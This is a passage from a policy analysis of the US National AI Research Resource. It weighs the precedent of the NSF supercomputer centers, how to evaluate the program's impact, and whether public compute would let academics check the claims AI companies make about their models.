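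Mosaic came from a center that employed good programmers and let them build things for other people to use. Computer time probably had little to do with it. Anyone counting Mosaic as part of the precedent for NAIRR would want NAIRR to have similar staff. The NAIRR Task Force set aside $15 million a year for the Operating Entity's own research and development, but the entire annual award of the center NSF has now funded is about half that amount.

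One success of this size is also weak evidence of how likely another is. Cornell's Programmer's Workbench, another tool from the same period, had far less influence than Mosaic. The 1995 panel knew of Mosaic's success but still advised NSF against giving the centers a leading role in building the country's information networks, because it feared that extra duties would distract them from supplying computing.

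### What the computer time added

Strong research groups tend to win computer time, and they would probably have done well without it. Suppose a committee gives time to a group that publishes ten papers a year and refuses a group that publishes four. A year later the first group publishes twelve and the second five. The first group now leads by seven papers, but it led by six before the award. The computer time can explain about one paper of that lead, or none if the stronger group was already growing faster.

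This appears to be a real problem, since the 1995 figures show that the leaders of large projects had bigger grants than other NSF grantees. A list of discoveries made on NSF machines has the same weakness, because the smog researchers, for example, might have found computer time elsewhere, perhaps a few years later.

One way around this is to compare users with similar people who did not have the machines. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reports that the computer scientist Amy Apon and colleagues made a similar comparison for campus supercomputers. They measured how efficiently university departments used faculty and graduate students to produce publications and PhDs, adjusting for the students' test scores. Chemistry departments at universities with one of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers were twice as efficient as those at universities without one, and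 civil engineering departments were 35% more efficient. Some other fields showed no gain. But a university that can afford such a machine can usually afford better laboratories too, and test scores reflect only a little of that advantage.

The Institute for Research on Innovation and Science (IRIS) at the University of Michigan planned a closer comparison for XSEDE. Its 2019 data covered nearly 400,000 research projects at 31 universities and the people who worked on them. In a preliminary analysis, IRIS (2020) matched more than 1,100 XSEDE allocations to lead researchers on federal grants, whose projects employed more than 6,300 people.

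IRIS proposed propensity-score matching for a six-month pilot. This method uses recorded characteristics, such as a team's field or funding, to estimate how likely each team was to use XSEDE. It then pairs each team that used XSEDE with a similar team that did not. IRIS would compare the two groups' publications and later federal funding.

In the example above, this would mean finding another ten-paper group that had no computer time. It would be a large improvement on the 1995 review, though it can't correct for anything missing from the records. Two chemistry teams may look identical in the records when only one has an idea that needs a supercomputer. Both IRIS documents describe plans and give no findings. XSEDE was also a partner in the study, and its head, John Towns, presented the study as part of an effort to "articulate the value brought to the community", which is a somewhat different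 aim from testing whether there was any value.

The NAIRR Task Force wanted an independent evaluator to compare NAIRR's results with a "counterfactual", an estimate of what would have happened without it. NAIRR's managers would first write down how they expected its money and activities to produce results, and they would collect baseline figures from the start. Early evaluations would mainly cover activities and immediate outputs. Later ones would cover medium-term outcomes in years four to six and broader impacts in years seven to nine.

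This is the right question, but the plan does not settle how to answer it. It would be harder to answer if nearly every federally funded AI researcher used NAIRR, as the Task Force assumed, because there would be almost nobody to compare them with. The pilot is a better opportunity for comparison because it has reached relatively few teams.

If the plan's schedule began with the pilot in January 2024, an evaluation of outcomes would not be due before 2027. NSF's count of research projects is what the plan calls an output, and it involves no comparison. Teams that the pilot turned down would be a natural comparison group, if there are enough of them. This method would hardly work for ACCESS's largest allocations, because almost every applicant in the September 2024 round received computing time.

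## Whether public compute lets academics check what AI companies claim

Some of NAIRR's supporters want academics to use it to check what AI companies say about their own models, a purpose the supercomputer centers never had. They argue that outsiders can't reproduce some of these claims because they lack compute, the processor time it takes to train or test a model. In their view, NAIRR would supply the compute, and academics would check the claims and publish the results freely, since they don't work for the companies.

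### Who makes the argument

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) began campaigning for a national resource in March 2020, with support from the leaders of 22 universities. In its white paper, *Building a National AI Research Resource*, Ho, King and colleagues (2021) expected the resource to help researchers audit large models and datasets for bias and privacy violations. They also wrote that it would be neither an antitrust tool nor a certification body, so no company would have to submit to an audit or respond to one.

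In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) took a set of 650 notable AI models and looked at the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs produced about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Besiroglu and colleagues expect large models to get less outside scrutiny as a result, and they want public compute to favor research on safety, security and how large models work internally. They accept that companies have reasons to test their own models. But customers and regulators often can't tell whether a model is safe, and a company may gain more by releasing early than by testing longer.

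The NAIRR Task Force listed auditing, testing and evaluation among the fields that NAIRR could help, and it wanted advocacy groups to be able to do this work too. It was more cautious about testbeds, which are controlled environments for trying out AI systems. It wanted NAIRR to offer testbeds that help developers decide whether a system is ready for its next stage of development, but for early-stage research and not for validating commercial products. A professor could still study a company's model on NAIRR, but NAIRR would not officially test it.

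### What it takes to check a claim

Many claims are about what a model can do, and anyone with paid access can test those. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has estimated the longest software tasks that various Claude models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The model runs on its developer's computers during such a test, so the tester mainly needs money for fees and people who can design good tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR's estimate for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours, which was about as much as METR could measure without new tasks, a limit that extra GPUs would not have raised.

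Compute matters much more for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers can look inside such a model or train it further, but they need their own GPUs. Google's BERT, a language model from 2018, is the best-known early example. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers on BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Some of those papers adapted BERT for new purposes and did not examine its flaws, so the count is a better measure of use than of scrutiny. Companies decide whether to release the weights at all, and many of the strongest models stay closed.

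Other claims are about training, such as that a certain method produces a certain result. Checking one can mean building a similar model from scratch. In late 2020 DeepMind, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced that its AlphaFold program could accurately predict the structure of proteins. Academics led by the University of Washington then built an open-source competitor, RoseTTAFold. Ho and colleagues cite this as a case of academics keeping science from becoming private, but it was also a check on DeepMind's claim, because a second group got the general approach to work. The case was unusually favorable because scientists can compare a predicted structure with laboratory measurements, and they have nothing so clear to compare a chatbot with.

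Public compute doesn't help academics check a claim when the evidence is in a company's own records. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings from its own models, and an outsider would need the company's logs to check it.

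Checking such claims requires access to the company's internal information. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic supplied a nonpublic document. It included an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. This access is useful, though Anthropic could choose what went into the document. The company now plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. That would help outsiders check claims of this kind far more than NAIRR could.

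### Could NAIRR repeat a training run?

The most ambitious check would be to repeat a company's full training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

If the four GPUs in each of the plan's servers are NVIDIA A100s, a standard choice for AI when the Task Force was working, each GPU can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. Training rarely gets close to that peak, so 40% of it is a reasonable assumption.

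- One node-hour: 4 GPUs × 312 trillion × 40% × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations
- 50 million node-hours: ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ operations

One training run of 10²⁶ operations would take fifty million node-hours, which is near the low end of the plan's initial annual capacity. It would use about all of NAIRR's first-year capacity and leave nothing for the other 50,000 researchers. The later target is about three times as large, enough for two or three such runs a year if NAIRR did nothing else.

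Many runs would need less compute than this. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that "in many cases they used considerably less", and adds that the totals include the training that follows the main run. A model that took 10²⁵ operations would need 5.6 million node-hours, or about 11% of the initial capacity. NAIRR could conceivably train one such model as a special project. But Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶.

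The arithmetic is also for a single machine, but the plan would spread NAIRR's servers among many providers. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 93,000 A100s in one place, more than all of NAIRR would have under the later target, although newer chips would reduce the number considerably.

A harder problem is that academics would not have the company's training recipe. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. A university team without those algorithms, or without the same training data, would probably get a weaker model from the same amount of compute, and couldn't tell whether the company had exaggerated or its own copy was just worse. The company would also have run many experiments before the final run, and a team working out the recipe independently would need compute for its own experiments.

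The machines NSF has bought are far smaller. At the same 40% use, the 136 newer H100 GPUs that San Diego added to Expanse for the pilot would take nearly 60 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. NVIDIA has offered pilot projects at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month, according to *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese technology site TechNews. If each server has eight H100s, four servers could perform about 3 × 10²² operations in a month, or one three-thousandth of 10²⁶. By a common rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model with five billion parameters on a trillion word fragments. A team could learn a lot about a training method that way, but it could not be sure the results would hold for a much larger model.

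NAIRR is very unlikely to close this gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had computing power equivalent to somewhat fewer than four million H100s at the end of 2025. The plan's later target implies at most 82,000 GPUs, or about 2% of that number even if every one were an H100.

### Is compute what stops academics?

Academics have much less compute than AI companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The paper also reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the data it cites include none from academia.

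The plan's average allocation equaled about six weeks a year of use of a server with the same number of GPUs. This would be a fairly small addition for the typical person in the survey, unless their GPUs were old or shared. The gain would be much larger for people with no GPUs and for the few teams that won large allocations.

Research spending also varies widely among universities. According to Allen and Taufer, computing departments at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on research in the latest survey year, up from $28.5 million a year earlier. Departments near the bottom spent about the same in both years. The survey covers only departments that grant PhDs. If the scrutiny argument depends on having many independent checkers, giving poorer departments more compute could add some.

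Studies of published papers give a less clear answer. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on leading conferences on language processing. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that papers using more compute tended to have more citations, but that compute had no strong connection with whether the research was academic or industrial. Neither result is much evidence about whether compute helps academics check companies' claims. Exposing a bad benchmark may take hardly any GPUs, and the data don't include researchers who never started a project because they lacked compute.

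The divide is clearer in the 2021 NeurIPS papers, where Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. They blame staffing as well as hardware. Large training runs need engineers who can spread the work over many processors and deal with breakdowns, while PhD students often work alone or in small groups. Money for cloud computing would not fix this by itself. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes commercial clouds as good enough for leading research but usually "prohibitively expensive", and suggests hiring research software engineers to work directly with scientists. If NAIRR gave out GPU time without such staff, many academics could not use it for anything large.

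### Would academics do the checking?

University researchers are freer to criticize AI companies than the companies' own staff are, and tenured professors have less reason to fear losing their jobs over it. Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others on the risks of large language models. One of the paper's Google co-authors reportedly lost their job afterward.

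Academics also seem more open with their work. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, about 81% of the purely academic teams released their code. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the rate for a purely industrial team would be about 32 percentage points lower. The sample is small, and releasing one's own code is different from testing someone else's model, but the gap is in the direction NAIRR's supporters would expect.

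Academics' choice of topics is a bigger problem for the argument. TechNews counted more than 700 pilot projects by June 2026, and its examples are protein prediction, epidemic monitoring, physics simulations and energy materials. These projects use AI as a tool for science, and none involves checking a company's claims. There appears to be no published figure for the share of pilot projects on AI safety, auditing or evaluation, but one would be easy enough to collect. The NAIRR Task Force wanted the Operating Entity to report what percentage of computing time went to environmental research, and it could do the same for auditing.

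There is also no particular reason to expect that share to be high. Allen and Taufer argue that when promotion depends on grants, faculty may study what they can get funding for instead of what they consider most important. Confirming a company's result by repeating its experiment is useful, but it probably won't help a researcher's career much.

One solution is to reserve some of NAIRR's resources for research on trustworthy AI, as the Task Force recommended in its interim report. Stanford HAI (2022) supported this recommendation in its comments, and Besiroglu and colleagues want similar priorities. Without them, NAIRR will probably produce a lot of good science but little scrutiny of AI companies' claims.

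### Cloud companies and donated computers

In October 2021, AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research groups that study AI's effects on society, asked the Task Force to advise against building NAIRR. They argued that NAIRR would have to license its computers and software from the big technology companies, because nobody else could provide AI computing on that scale in the near future. In their view, public money would then make those companies more powerful and harder to regulate.

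They wanted the money to go to scholarships and research on AI's social effects, and they wanted a pause until the government had worked out how to protect private data. They also objected to the idea that AI research means work on big computers, noting that much of what the public knows about AI's harms comes from law, anthropology, history and community organizations. This is a good point against the scrutiny argument in particular, since someone investigating how a city uses an algorithm may need documents and interviews more than GPUs. When the pilot began, AI Now's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, was still skeptical in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

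The two groups supported their prediction with a remark that HAI's director, John Etchemendy, made to the journal *Science*. He called building something like a supercomputer center "a huge mistake", because its equipment would soon be out of date, while cloud companies pay to keep theirs current. The head of the institute that first proposed NAIRR was thus arguing against copying the NSF centers, which is awkward for anyone who presents them as its precedent.

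HAI's white paper, published the same month, took a middle position. Ho and colleagues recommended renting from cloud companies to start quickly while piloting publicly owned machines. They reasoned that owning hardware is cheaper when it is busy nearly all the time, and they used XSEDE as one of their case studies. They replied that NAIRR was never meant to solve the problem of the companies' power, and that antitrust policy deserved its own proposals. They also disclosed that HAI received money and cloud computing from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, though they said no donor was involved in the white paper. This support makes AI Now's suspicion easier to understand, though it doesn't refute the white paper's case.

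Universities had been running shared supercomputers for decades, and several of those machines now serve the pilot, so AI Now and Data & Society were wrong to say there was no alternative to the big technology companies. They were closer to the truth about large-scale work. Few public machines can give a researcher thousands of GPUs at once, so someone who needs that many may end up using a cloud company anyway.

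Donations could also discourage criticism, because a company can stop giving whenever it likes and a professor who depends on its gift may hesitate to embarrass it. The risk is probably modest with NVIDIA, which mainly sells chips and is harmed little by criticism of another company's chatbot. It is greater when the donor made the model being studied. Manufacturers also gave discounts to the supercomputer centers of the 1980s, but the researchers there were studying smog and galaxies, not the manufacturers' claims. It would help if NAIRR's reviewers chose the projects instead of the donors.

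### Access and legal protection

To test whether a model will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help. Companies generally forbid such requests in their terms of service, so the researcher could lose the account and might worry about a lawsuit. Free GPU time doesn't remove either risk. Some researchers therefore consider legal protection for good-faith testing, often called a "safe harbor", more urgent than compute, and it would also cost very little.

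Companies offer some access voluntarily. *After the Award* (2026), a paper on the "authorization gap" in academic access to frontier AI, lists researcher access programs at Anthropic and OpenAI. These programs can be valuable, but the company running one can decide who gets in and on what terms, which is a weakness if the purpose is to check that company.

The case for putting access and legal protection first is strong for closed models, because tests of their behavior run on the company's computers anyway. It is much weaker for open-weight models. Researchers can already download those without asking for an account, but they often lack enough GPUs to run them.

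The two approaches could also work together. Besiroglu and colleagues favor "structured access", in which a company lets outsiders study a model under controlled conditions without handing it over. They note that these programs have no standard rules, and that companies and researchers still have to settle who should qualify and how to protect trade secrets. They suggest that NAIRR could write the rules. It might be well placed to do so, because a program that buys cloud services for thousands of researchers could make the right to test models a condition of the contract, which a single professor could not.
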